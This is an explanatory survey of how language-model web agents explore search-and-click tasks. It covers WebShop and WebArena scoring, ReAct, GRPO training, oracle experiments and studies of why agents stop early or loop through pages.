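# Exploration in language-model web agents: why search-and-click tasks stall and how exploration methods are evaluated

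## What must an agent explore in a search-and-click task?

A web agent is a program that uses a website on a person's behalf. In recent web agents, a large language model reads the text of a page, writes an action such as a search query or a click, and then reads the resulting page. Typical tasks are finding a pair of shoes under a price limit, looking up an old order or changing an account setting. In a search-and-click task, the agent types queries and clicks links or buttons until it reaches the right page, item or answer.

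An agent starts a search-and-click task knowing very little about what the site contains. It has to learn by acting, and it can take only a limited number of actions. Exploration means acting to learn what the site contains or how it behaves, while exploitation means using what is already known to finish the task. How much exploration a task needs depends on the site and on how the result is scored. Much of the research tests agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and WebArena, a set of working websites that researchers run on their own machines.

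### The agent loop and ReAct

An episode is one attempt at a task. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, usually the text of the current page, and chooses an action $a_t$. The resulting page is the next observation. The episode ends when the agent takes a final action, such as buying an item or giving an answer, or when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions the experimenter allows. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions.

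In the standard description, the agent chooses each action from its context, which is everything that has happened so far in the episode:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each action $a_t$ in context $c_t$. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with any instructions and examples the designer includes in its prompt.

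*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added "thoughts" to this loop, and most later agents have them in some form. A thought is free text that the agent can write in addition to acting on the site. It doesn't change the site or bring back a new page, but it joins the context, so later actions can draw on it. The researchers did not train the model to do this on shopping tasks. They showed it one worked example of a shopping episode with thoughts, and it continued in the same format on new tasks.

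That example is typical of a short episode, with five actions on the site and two written thoughts. The instruction is to buy a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin for less than 50 dollars. The agent searches for those words and gets a results page whose header gives a total of 50 results. It writes a thought that two of the listed products fit and that it can check the first one. It opens that product, writes a second thought that the options "bright citrus" and "3 ounce" match the request, clicks both options and buys.

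### What the agent cannot see

An agent on a results page sees some titles and prices, but not the next page of results, the options for each product, or the products that a different query would return. Researchers call this partial observability, because each observation reveals only part of the site's state. The agent explores to uncover the rest.

The same click can be exploration or exploitation. Opening a product page is exploration if the agent needs to learn whether the product comes in blue, and exploitation if it already learned that on an earlier visit and has come back to buy. A count of clicks or page views is therefore a poor measure of exploration without a record of what the agent had already seen.

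WebShop and WebArena are also deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so repeating a query returns the same list. This differs from many textbook exploration problems, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, where repeating an action helps because it gives another noisy sample. Page text that the agent has already seen in the same episode is a duplicate observation, which adds nothing unless the earlier copy has dropped out of the context. New information comes from frontier states, which are pages the agent has reached that still have untried actions.

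### WebShop

The shop in *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.18 million real products copied from amazon.com, in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions. For each one, a worker saw a target product with its attributes and options, and wrote a request that should lead a shopper to it without copying out the whole title. The price limit is always higher than the target's price, so at least one product meets every requirement and the agent never has to work out that a request is impossible.

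The shop has four types of page, and each allows only certain actions.

| Page | What it shows | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A search bar | Type a query, which opens the results |
| Results | A numbered page of products | Open a product, move to the next or previous page, go back to the search page |
| Item | One product with its price and options | Select an option, open the description or overview, go back to the search page, buy |
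| Item-detail | Further text about the product | Return to the item page, go back to the search page |

Buying ends the episode. An agent can enter a query only on the search page, so from a product page it needs two actions to run a new search. The item page in the ReAct example also has a "Prev" button, and the WebShop paper's guide for human shoppers describes a button that leads from a product back to the results.

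The search engine ranks products with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query. Each query returns the 50 best matches, on five pages of ten. According to the appendix to the WebShop paper, when the query is the instruction text itself, the target product is on the first page nearly a third of the time and missing from all 50 results more than half of the time. In the remaining cases, roughly a sixth, the agent can find the target by looking through later pages. When the target is missing from the results, the agent needs a different query, or a different product that satisfies the same request.

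In WebShop, an agent can explore queries, result pages and individual products, and some of these take far more actions than others. A new query takes an action or two and can replace all 50 candidates. Turning a page takes one action and shows ten new ones. Opening a product and returning to the list takes two actions and reveals the options for a single candidate, and reading its description takes two more. Opening every product from one query would take about a hundred clicks, so any practical agent has to use titles and prices to choose which products to open.

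The number of products in the shop can also differ between experiments. According to a copy of WebShop's installation notes on Ecosyste.ms, the code loads only 1,000 products by default, and users must change a settings file to load them all. A search over 1,000 products has far fewer wrong candidates than a search over 1.18 million, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable, even when both are reported under the name WebShop.

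#### How WebShop scores a purchase

The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 when it buys, and nothing before that. Write $U_{att}$ and $U_{opt}$ for the attributes and options that the instruction asks for, and $u_{price}$ for its price limit. Write $Y_{att}$, $Y_{opt}$ and $y_{price}$ for the attributes, selected options and price of the product that the agent bought. The reward is then

$$r = r_{type} \cdot \frac{|U_{att} \cap Y_{att}| + |U_{opt} \cap Y_{opt}| + \mathbf{1}[y_{price} \le u_{price}]}{|U_{att}| + |U_{opt}| + 1}$$

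The fraction is the share of requirements the purchase meets, counting the price limit as one. The factor $r_{type}$ compares the purchase's title and category with the target's and lowers the reward when the two are plainly different kinds of product. Without it, an agent asked for cruelty-free plant-based meat could earn the full reward for buying cruelty-free butter. The agent never sees the list of attributes behind $Y_{att}$ and has to infer them from the product's text.

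One of the paper's own instructions makes a convenient example. A shopper wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain and have puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The scoring program holds this as two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit, which makes four requirements. Suppose the agent buys a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker at 60 dollars in red. It meets three of the four, so

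$$r = r_{type} \cdot \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}\, r_{type}$$

If the product type is right, the purchase earns 0.75.

WebShop reports a task score and a success rate based on these rewards. The task score is the average reward times 100, so buying the red sneaker counts as 75 in that average. The success rate is the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1, so buying the red sneaker counts as a failure, just as buying an unrelated product would.

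The two figures ask for different amounts of exploration. Say the agent has the red sneaker on the screen after a few actions. Let $p$ be the chance that further searching turns up a full match within the step budget, and let $f$ be the reward that the agent ends up with if it does not. Searching on is better for the task score when

$$p + (1 - p) f > 0.75$$

If an agent can always go back and buy the red sneaker, $f = 0.75$ and any chance of a full match makes further search worthwhile. If it cannot find its way back, or runs out of steps without buying anything, $f = 0$ and it should search on only if $p$ is above 0.75. Buying the near miss early is therefore a sensible policy for an agent that is bad at returning to earlier pages. A near miss does not count toward the success rate, so searching on can only help by that measure.

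Agents can rank differently on task score and success rate. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (Yuan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists WebShop results for several agents that work from prompts alone. GPT-4o has a task score of 31.8 and a success rate of 23.7%. Qwen2.5-1.5B with ReAct prompting, a much smaller model, has a higher task score, 40.1, but a success rate of only 11.3%. Excluding fully successful episodes, GPT-4o averaged about 11 points per episode and the small model about 32, so the small model got most of its score from partly correct purchases.

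The reward is also stricter than a human judge. When the WebShop team re-scored 100 purchases by expert shoppers, the score rose from the program's 81.5 points to 89.9. For average shoppers it rose only from 74.9 to 76.3. The program's reward depends on exact wording, so a bag described as "easy carry" gets no credit for being lightweight. A follow-up paper, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, proposes a reward function that recognises synonyms and similar wording. Until experiments use something like it, some near misses in WebShop results will be purchases that a real customer would have been happy with.

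### WebArena

WebShop has one kind of site and one kind of goal. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed *WebArena* to be closer to ordinary web use. It has working versions of four kinds of site: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects, and the content-management system behind an online store. It also includes a map, a copy of Wikipedia and some user manuals. Researchers host everything themselves and can reset it to the same starting state, which they can't do with live websites.

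The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with several variants each. In some, the agent must find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others, it must reach a particular page or change something, for example by posting a question in a forum or deleting a certain person's reviews. The agent can click, type, scroll, hover, open and switch tabs, go back and forward, and go directly to a web address.

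An agent has more to explore in WebArena than in WebShop. Every WebShop task uses the same four page types, and only the products change. In WebArena, the agent may also have to find where a site puts a function, such as the order history or a repository setting. Experimenters can also limit the observation to the part of the page that fits on the screen, in which case the agent has to scroll to see the rest.

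Exploring can also do damage, and trying a button to see what it does is riskier in WebArena than in WebShop. The only WebShop action that the agent cannot undo is the purchase, which ends the episode anyway. A WebArena agent that deletes the wrong review changes the site's database, and the "go back" action returns it to the previous address but does not restore the review.

WebArena scores only the outcome, not the steps the agent took to reach it. For questions, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by exact match, by checking for required phrases, or by using GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same. For other tasks, a small program inspects the site. For example, if the task was to post a question in the New York forum, the program finds the latest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words. Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard page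 describes the benchmark as free of language-model judges, which is true of these site checks but not of the GPT-4 comparison in the original paper.

Each task earns 1 or 0. An agent that writes the right post in the wrong forum gets the same result as one that never left the home page, so there is no equivalent of the red sneaker, and an agent gains nothing by settling for an approximate result. The drawback is that the score says nothing about how close a failed episode came. (The best agent in the original paper completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%; the top entry on Steel.dev's leaderboard is at 71.6%.)

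Some WebArena tasks have no solution, and these call for a kind of exploration that WebShop does not. One asks for the shop's contact number, which appears nowhere on the site, so the correct response is to report that the task cannot be done. To justify that answer, the agent has to check the places where the number would be. An agent that gives up after one page gets the same score on this task as one that checks thoroughly, but it will lose points if it does the same on tasks that have a solution.

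### ALFWorld and the evidence for ReAct

Researchers have also tested several of the methods for web agents on ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text-based household simulator in which an agent types commands to find objects and clean, heat, cool or move them. The difficulty is similar to that of exploring a website, because the agent reads only about the place where it is standing and may have to open one cabinet after another to find a lettuce.

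ReAct tested agents on ALFWorld and WebShop with and without written thoughts. With the same example episodes but no thoughts, the best of six prompts solved 45% of 134 unseen ALFWorld games. With thoughts, the best prompt solved 71% and the average prompt 57%. On WebShop, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. These results suggest that reasoning before acting helps the agent decide where to look.

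*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that reading. The paper varied the content and placement of the thoughts and the choice of examples, and concluded that the gains in tasks like ALFWorld come from how closely the examples resemble the task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms hurt performance. The two papers' results are compatible, since thoughts may help in one fixed set-up without being the main reason the prompt works.

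If the second paper is right, the content of the example matters a good deal. The deodorant episode contains one search and one opened product. The agent never turns a page, rejects an item or goes back. A model that follows this example closely has therefore been shown how to buy something but not how to explore. The original experiments did not test whether this accounts for much of what ReAct agents do on WebShop, because they did not vary the example in this respect.

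### Learning from episodes

Prompting leaves the base model unchanged. The alternative is to train it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to the rewards it receives when attempting tasks. An episode run to collect training data is called a rollout. Most of this work uses policy-gradient methods, which make each action in a rollout more or less probable in the context where it occurred. The size and direction of the change depend on the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected.

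The methods differ in where the expectation comes from. Older ones train a second model to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, avoids this by running the same task several times and comparing the results. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, that saves the memory that the second model would take up. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

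$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that, in four rollouts of the sneaker task, one buys the right sneaker (reward 1), two buy the red one (0.75 each) and one buys something useless (0). The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so the advantages are $+1$, $+\tfrac{1}{3}$, $+\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{5}{3}$. Training makes the two near misses more likely, along with whatever early stopping led to them. If the same rollouts are scored as all or nothing, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful rollout gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and the other three get about $-0.58$ each. Training then makes the near misses less likely, but it penalizes them as much as the useless purchase. If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

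In its basic form, GRPO also gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, so the query that found the right sneaker gets as much credit as a pointless return to a page the agent had already read. Yuan and colleagues identify this as a main weakness of GRPO for tasks with many steps.

Running each task several times also lets evaluators measure pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ episodes. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary success rate. How fast it rises with $k$ depends on how varied the attempts are. For example, an agent whose every attempt at any task has an independent 30% chance of success has a pass@5 of $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. An agent that always solves the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same success rate, but its pass@5 is still 30%.

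*DeepSeekMath* reports that after training with GRPO, the model's majority answer over several attempts was right more often on two sets of mathematics problems, but pass@k did not improve. The paper interprets this as training making correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve, not giving it new abilities. An agent trained on WebShop could similarly raise its success rate by buying more reliably from the products it already tends to find, without becoming able to reach more of the shop.

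## Do agents fail to find the right item or to recognise it?

In WebShop, an agent's query may return no product that meets every requirement. If the results do include one, the agent may never open it, may open it and then leave, or may buy it in the wrong size. The remedy depends on the failure. An agent that writes poor queries needs to reach more of the shop. If it passes over good products instead, it needs to read more carefully, since further exploration would mostly give it more products to misjudge.

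In the original WebShop paper, Yao and colleagues made the first attempt to distinguish failing to find the right item from failing to recognise it. They studied small models they had trained for the shop, whereas most later work prompts large language models, so the numbers below describe an early kind of agent.

### How the first agents and the experts shopped

The simplest agent followed a fixed rule. It searched for the exact text of the instruction, opened the first result and bought it without selecting any options. The imitation agent used two models trained on the same 1,012 human shopping episodes, one to write queries and one to choose which button to click on the current page. A third agent started as the imitation agent and then received reinforcement learning, which changed how it clicked and how it picked from ten candidate queries, but not the model that wrote them.

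Yao and colleagues evaluated these agents and expert human shoppers on the same 500 test instructions. The option score is the share of requested options, such as size or colour, that the purchased item had. The last three columns are averages per episode.

| Shopper | Success rate | Task score | Option score | States visited | Items opened | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 45.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
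| Imitation | 29.1% | 59.9 | 45.2 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 62.4 | 38.9 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Human experts | 59.6% | 82.1 | 73.9 | 11.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The experts succeeded twice as often as the imitation agent, yet they opened only slightly more products and made hardly any more searches. They made a single search in about three quarters of their episodes. This suggests that much of their advantage came from which products they opened and what they did on the product page. Some episodes were much longer than average. In one, an expert opened 16 products before buying, and another ran to 114 states.

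In one of the paper's examples, an expert found the right product by revising the search. The instruction asked for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The expert first searched with the measurements spelled out, opened a product and rejected it, then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades" because sellers tend to abbreviate. The next product had the right size, and buying it earned the full reward. The agent trained with reinforcement learning searched for shades "65 inches in width", opened one product and bought it without selecting a size, for a reward of 0.2. The agent made one mistake in the query and another on the product page, and we can't tell from a single episode which mattered more.

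Some of the less successful human workers shopped like the agent, searching once, opening a plausible product and buying it even though it lacked the requested options. Yao and colleagues attribute this to impatience.

### Reinforcement learning made the agent greedier

The imitation agent visited 9.4 states per episode on average. After reinforcement learning, its episodes were about half as long, with an average of 4.5 states according to the paper's table and a later passage. Another passage has 4.8, which is probably a slip.

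Going by the maximum values in the table, the agent trained with reinforcement learning never visited more than five states in a test episode, never opened a second product and never made a second search. That left about two clicks after the search and the opened product, enough to select a size and a colour. The agent behaved this way even though Yao and colleagues had included a term in the training objective that favours varied actions, to stop it from settling on one habit too soon.

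The training raised the scores for attributes, product type and price, and the task score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but the option score fell from 45.2 to 38.9. The success rate dropped by 0.4 points, which is small compared with the variation of about 2.4 points between the imitation agent's training runs. The agent had become better at picking products that were mostly right, and WebShop gives high rewards for those.

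The agent had almost no memory, which probably contributed, because an agent that can't remember a good product has little to gain from looking at another one. It chose its clicks based on the current page. The imitation agent's score fell from 59.9 to 57.3 when one earlier page and the last five actions were added to its input. Yao and colleagues instead conclude that training needs a better balance of exploration and exploitation, for example through extra rewards for exploring.

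The imitation agent visited twice as many states as the agent trained with reinforcement learning but succeeded no more often, so the extra states in its longer episodes did not lead to more full matches.

Later work shows that reinforcement learning need not lower the option score. In *ShopSimulator*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese shop from products on Taobao and trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning alone again produced short episodes. But when the model first imitated 6,000 successful episodes by GPT-4.1 and was then trained with reinforcement learning, its option score rose from 41.9 to 47.3 on tasks with a single, complete request, and its success rate rose from 32.5% to 38.9%. The reward probably helped, because it multiplied the shares of attributes and options met, whereas WebShop's added them. The red sneaker that earned 0.75 in WebShop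 would have earned nothing. The paper doesn't report the same two-stage training with WebShop's additive reward, so it's uncertain how much the reward contributed.

### The choice oracle

Yao and colleagues built a "choice oracle" to separate searching from choosing. Given one query, it opens every product in the results, tries every combination of options and buys the product and options with the highest reward. It can do this because it has access to the hidden reward and each product's hidden attributes. Each episode takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

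With the instruction text as the query, the oracle succeeded on 85.4% of tasks and the fixed rule on 9.6%. The oracle succeeded on 84.2% with the imitation agent's top query, 85.6% with the experts' first queries and 87.8% with their last queries. Yao and colleagues conclude that choosing the right actions is a major bottleneck, and that good queries still matter.

Experts used more than one query in only about 126 of the 500 episodes. The difference of 2.2 percentage points between their first and last queries amounts to 11 tasks, so rewriting the query made a full match available in roughly one in eleven of the episodes where an expert tried it.

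The 85.4% is surprising because the same query leaves the target product out of the results more than half of the time. So in more than a third of all tasks, the oracle must have found a full match in another product. Several products often satisfy the same WebShop task, so an agent that never sees the target may still find what it needs.

These figures give a rough limit on how many failures the query can explain. The imitation agent failed on about 71 of every 100 tasks. In about 16 of those, its top query returned no product that would have earned the full reward. In the other 55 or so, at least one such product was among the 50 results.

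### What the oracle cannot separate

"Somewhere in the 50 results" covers a lot. Let $C$ be the event that the results contain a full match, $O$ the event that the agent opens one, and $R$ the event that it then recognises the match, selects the right options and buys. For an agent that makes one search,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(C) \cdot P(O \mid C) \cdot P(R \mid C, O)$$

The oracle opens everything and judges perfectly, so it sets the last two factors to 1 and measures only $P(C)$. For the imitation agent, $P(C)$ is about 0.84 and the success rate is 0.29, which leaves about 0.35 for the product of the other two factors. (This is approximate, because the agent sometimes searched again and didn't always use its top query.) The agent might have opened a full match 35% of the time and always recognised it, opened one every time and recognised it 35% of the time, or had a rate of about 59%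 for both steps. The oracle experiment is consistent with all three possibilities, but more exploration would help greatly in the first case and not at all in the second.

Two weaker oracles could show whether agents fail to find the right item or fail to recognise it, but the WebShop paper reports neither. One would open every result and leave the agent to judge them. The other would judge perfectly, but only among the products the agent had opened.

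Its experiments with parts of the imitation agent give a partial answer. Replacing the learned queries with the instruction text lowered the success rate by about 3 points. Replacing the pretrained language model that chose the clicks with an untrained one cut the success rate by nearly two thirds. Understanding the page text evidently mattered far more than writing a better query, but the same model also decided when to turn a page or go back, so this comparison reflects exploration as well as recognition.

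The oracle also understates how much queries matter to an agent that opens only one or two products. It picks the match whether it is ranked first or fiftieth, so the query hardly affects its success. The paper mentions the opposite extreme in a footnote, where searching for the target's exact name almost always ranks it first and makes the choice trivial. Whether the query or the choice looks like the bottleneck therefore depends on which one the experimenter holds fixed.

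The oracle maximises a reward that is stricter than a human judge, so some of the gap between people and the oracle is not a failure to recognise the right item.

### Passing over the right product

Later studies of larger models examined failed episodes. *HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a list of milestones for each task and a new hint before every action, based on stored successful episodes. With this method, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 40% of 200 WebShop tasks, compared with 8% with ReAct prompting.

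In one of the remaining failures, the correct item appeared in the first search results, but the agent ignored it in favour of less suitable ones. In other episodes, the agent bought a product without reading the description and so missed requirements such as a lace closure or water resistance. In another, the instruction asked for a 6.76-ounce size, and the agent found the product but bought the default size. The first and last cases required no further searching.

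They don't report how common such cases were. Their prompts also told the agent that it could not click "Next" and had to find a suitable product on the first page. It therefore couldn't fail by neglecting to turn a page, and it could reach a match ranked eleventh or lower only by changing the query. The examples show that capable models pass over good products, but not that this is the models' main problem.

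*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) breaks down 62 failed WebShop episodes. In half of them, the agent bought the right kind of product in the wrong size, colour or quantity. In 15% it bought something from the wrong category, which the paper attributes to a poor first query, and in 8% the category was right but few of the attributes were. In the other 27% it ran out of steps, typically while repeating the same searches and clicks. The first group makes up about two thirds of the failures that ended in a purchase. Some of that group could still be search failures, if the product bought didn't come in the requested size but another one in the shop did.

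The pattern in ShopSimulator is similar. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors Claude Sonnet 4 made in conversations with a simulated shopper. The search errors included abandoning results that matched the request well. In nearly 80% of the purchase errors, the agent bought a product without confirming the details or after the shopper had rejected it.

### Failing to retrieve it at all

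*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) separates failures to find an item from failures to recognise it, which the choice oracle can't do. Its agents had to find all the offers in four simulated shops that met a request. Some agents queried a search index and read the returned text directly instead of clicking through pages, so they saw every product they retrieved. The paper divides the missed products into those that no query retrieved and those that the agent retrieved but left out of its answer.

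Whether agents failed to find products or to recognise them depended heavily on the model, even on the same shops and tasks. With the search index, GPT-4.1 missed 63 products, almost all because it failed to find them; it had never retrieved 59. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 84 but had retrieved 47 of them, so more than half of its omissions were failures to recognise a match. Both models typically queried the index only once or twice per task. Incomplete searching hurts performance more here than in WebShop, because these tasks ask for every matching offer, while one match is enough in WebShop.

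Failure to find the right item accounts for a larger share of errors among agents that research factual questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six such agents using the same search engine. In five, between 51.6% and 64.1% of the wrong answers came from episodes in which the agent had retrieved none of the key documents for the question. Episodes in which it had retrieved only some of them count as failures to use the evidence. The paper traces the missing documents to the agents' queries, not to the search engine. A factual question may depend on one particular document, with no substitute like those available for products in WebShop.

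An agent can retrieve a relevant page without reading it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) treats evidence that was listed but never opened as a separate kind of failure. In one traced example, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. Three of the four relevant pages appeared in the agent's search results, but it opened none of them before naming a different mosque.

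## Why do agents stop early or circle through the same pages?

The agent that named the wrong mosque without opening the relevant pages stopped too early. An agent stops early when it ends an episode, by buying, answering or giving up, while some untried options are still worth the steps they would take. Other agents loop, using actions on pages or queries that can't give them new information. They return to the same pages or repeat the same query until the step budget runs out.

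Both failures appeared in some of the first agents that could read screenshots. In 2024, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V would search a shop's site for a product and give up if it did not see the product on the results page. In another task, the agent had to compare two makeup palettes in separate tabs and spent most of the episode switching between the tabs.

### One task, three episodes

This invented example uses the earlier request for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent may take 20 actions, and its first query returns 50 products on five pages. The third product is a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker that comes only in red or grey. The only full match is fourteenth, on page two, and its title gives the colour as "navy".

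| Action | Agent that finds the match | Agent that stops early | Agent that loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches | Searches | Searches |
| 2 | Opens the third product | Opens the third product | Opens the third product |
| 3 | Returns to the results | Selects red | Returns to the results |
| 4 | Turns to page two | Buys | Turns to page two |
| 5 | Opens the fourteenth product | | Turns to page three |
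| 6 | Selects black and blue | | Returns to page two |
| 7 | Buys | | Returns to page one |
| 8 | | | Opens the third product again |
| 9 | | | Goes to the search page |
| 10 | | | Searches for the same words in a new order |
| 11–20 | | | Repeats much the same actions |
| Reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The agent that stops early goes wrong at action 3, when it accepts a colour the shopper did not ask for. The looping agent makes a better choice at that step but still ends up with nothing. At action 4 the matching product is on the screen, but the agent skips it because of the word "navy". From action 6 on, it sees only pages it has already read. Its new search returns the same 50 products because BM25 ignores word order. The loop began when the agent failed to recognise the right item, and an agent that has wrongly ruled out the answer may have no useful pages left to visit.

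At action 4 the agent could also have written a new query instead of turning the page. When the query is the instruction text, the target product is on the first page about a third of the time and on a later page about a sixth of the time. If it is not on the first page, then

$$P(\text{on pages 2 to 5} \mid \text{not on page 1}) \approx \frac{1/6}{1 - 1/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Clicking "next" four times therefore gives the agent a one-in-four chance of seeing the target. The chance of finding a suitable product is higher, because other products often meet the same request. A new query takes two actions instead of four, though it may not return anything better. Once the agent has read all five pages carefully, rereading them will not turn up anything new.

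### How often do agents loop?

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 100 WebShop tasks and found that the early failures were mainly search and pagination loops. A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and the rules that apply between actions. The researchers started with a hand-written harness. After each round of episodes, Claude Opus 4.6 studied the transcripts and proposed changes to the harness, while the model doing the shopping stayed the same. Each episode was limited to 20 actions, and a task counted as solved if either of two attempts earned the full reward.

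With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the shopper, the share of solved tasks rose from 60% to a peak of 76% in the seventh round. GPT-5.4 rose from 55% to 73%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 36% to 49%. In the early failures, agents kept rewording their queries or cycled through result pages without buying. The changes included prompt rules for searching more efficiently and committing earlier, and warnings that appeared when an agent began to repeat itself.

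These changes reduced pagination loops, but the loops still accounted for 21% of the remaining failures among the 100 tasks. Wrong products accounted for 46%, including cases where the agent bought a weak match before comparing alternatives. Mishandled colours and unchecked details accounted for 17% each.

Telling agents to commit earlier may have caused this shift by turning some loops into hasty purchases. It may also have exposed mistakes that the loops had hidden, since an agent stuck in a loop never gets as far as buying the wrong item. The published shares aren't enough to tell which effect was larger.

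The 76% probably overestimates how well the final harness would do on new tasks. It is the best result from several rounds, and the researchers measured it on the same 100 tasks they used to choose the changes. They did not test the harness on any other tasks. A success rate near 60% on 100 tasks also has a standard error of about 5 points, so a few points of the gain could come from chance.

Loops were even more common in a small agent that worked from screenshots of live websites. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 recorded steps and sorted 100 of its episodes by how they went. The episodes came from Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real sites, and were limited to 30 actions each.

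| What happened | Episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clicked the same spot at least four times with no change to the page | 29 |
| Went back at least three times | 22 |
| Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20 |
| Finished or gave an answer | 11 |
| Met an "access denied" page, CAPTCHA or other block against bots | 9 |
| Ran out of steps without any of these patterns | 8 |
| Took no action | 1 |

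Tang and colleagues call the first three groups, which make up 71 of the 100 episodes, "unproductive repetition". The label fits clicking a dead button four times, but it may not fit going back three times, because a shopper who opens three products from a list and rejects each one also goes back three times. By this rule, the human expert who opened 16 products before buying in WebShop would probably have counted as stuck in a loop.

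The table is also hard to reconcile with the agent's 33% success rate on the full benchmark. Only 11 of these episodes ended with the agent finishing the task or giving an answer. The sample may have been unlucky, or some of the 71 episodes may have succeeded. The researchers assigned each episode to a single group by an order of priority, so an episode in which the agent looped for a while and then recovered could have been put in a loop group.

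### Stopping with the evidence unread

Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) read the logs of shopping agents in *AgenticShop* and found that they often stopped on a listing page with a few alternatives in view, before opening any product. The benchmark has 350 tasks in which an agent searches the open web for products that suit a particular shopper and is told to return links to the products themselves.

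They don't count these cases, but their figures on faulty links allow a rough estimate. For the four agents that operated a browser, between 33% and 59% of the returned products had an unusable link. Most of the unusable links were invalid, but 13% to 28% led to a search page, a product list or another page that wasn't for a specific product. Multiplying the two percentages for each agent shows that these links made up 5% to 17% of all returned products. The true share of early exits could be higher, because an agent that stops at a list and then makes up a product's address would be counted under invalid links.

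Some agents in *AgenticShop* correctly judged that a product was over budget or would not ship to the shopper's address, but they did not act on that judgement and stopped after searching only one site. In episodes where every link was valid, however, Kim and colleagues saw the same kind of agent sometimes return to an earlier page after opening an unsuitable product.

Stopping early does more harm when a task needs several pages. *GTA*, a 2026 benchmark, has tasks that require an agent to combine information from different pages or websites, and people complete 85% of them. *GTA* reports that in a random sample of 100 failed tasks, the agent did not reach all the required pages in 90%. In an overlapping 40%, it relied too heavily on the search box when following the site's own links would have worked better. Some agents also gave a final answer after finding only part of the evidence, but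 the 90% is not a rate of early stopping because it includes agents that got lost.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) lists failing to open detailed pages after a search among agents' errors on live websites. One advantage of OpenAI's Operator, the strongest agent in the comparison, was that it used filters better, while the others relied on broad keyword searches. Filtering lets an agent narrow the results it already has instead of starting over with a new search.

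### Queries that never get broader

An agent can also get stuck at the search box. In *DeepShop*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four web agents, all running on GPT-4o, on 150 shopping requests, with up to 15 actions per request. The requests combined product details with filters, such as a minimum customer rating, and sometimes a sort order, such as lowest price first. The best agent completed 32% of them.

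The agents often packed too many of these requirements into one query. When the search returned nothing suitable, they did not go back and try a broader one. In one traced episode, the agent opened a product page to check for a one-year warranty and found none. It then kept scrolling down that page looking for an alternative, although the alternatives were on the results page. In other episodes, the agent repeatedly typed filtering and sorting requirements into the search box, although the site could apply them only through its menus.

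Lyu and colleagues attribute the first two errors to a weak ability to assess the current state and replan. They give examples but no counts, so we can't tell how much of the 68% failure rate these errors explain. Some failures had a simpler cause. For example, the agents had no action for dragging a slider, so one that needed a price range of 100 to 300 dollars clicked the "Go" button beside the slider without moving it. Better replanning would not have let the agent move the slider, though it might have led it to another way to limit the price.

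The opposite error is to abandon useful results. *Needle in the Web* (2025) tests whether agents can find a particular web page from a description. Some agents found several pages that met part of the description and sensibly decided to narrow the results. But they confused searching within those results with running a new search, so they searched the whole web again with different keywords and got largely unrelated pages.

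An agent can lose progress when it doesn't carry over what it learned from the previous search. This looks like exploration because every query is new and so are most of the pages, so counting repeated actions would not detect the problem.

### Do agents look past the first page?

These error analyses provide little information about paging specifically. *HarnessX* counts agents that turned pages too often, but not agents that should have turned to page two and didn't. The two errors would need different remedies, and an average number of page turns would not distinguish between them.

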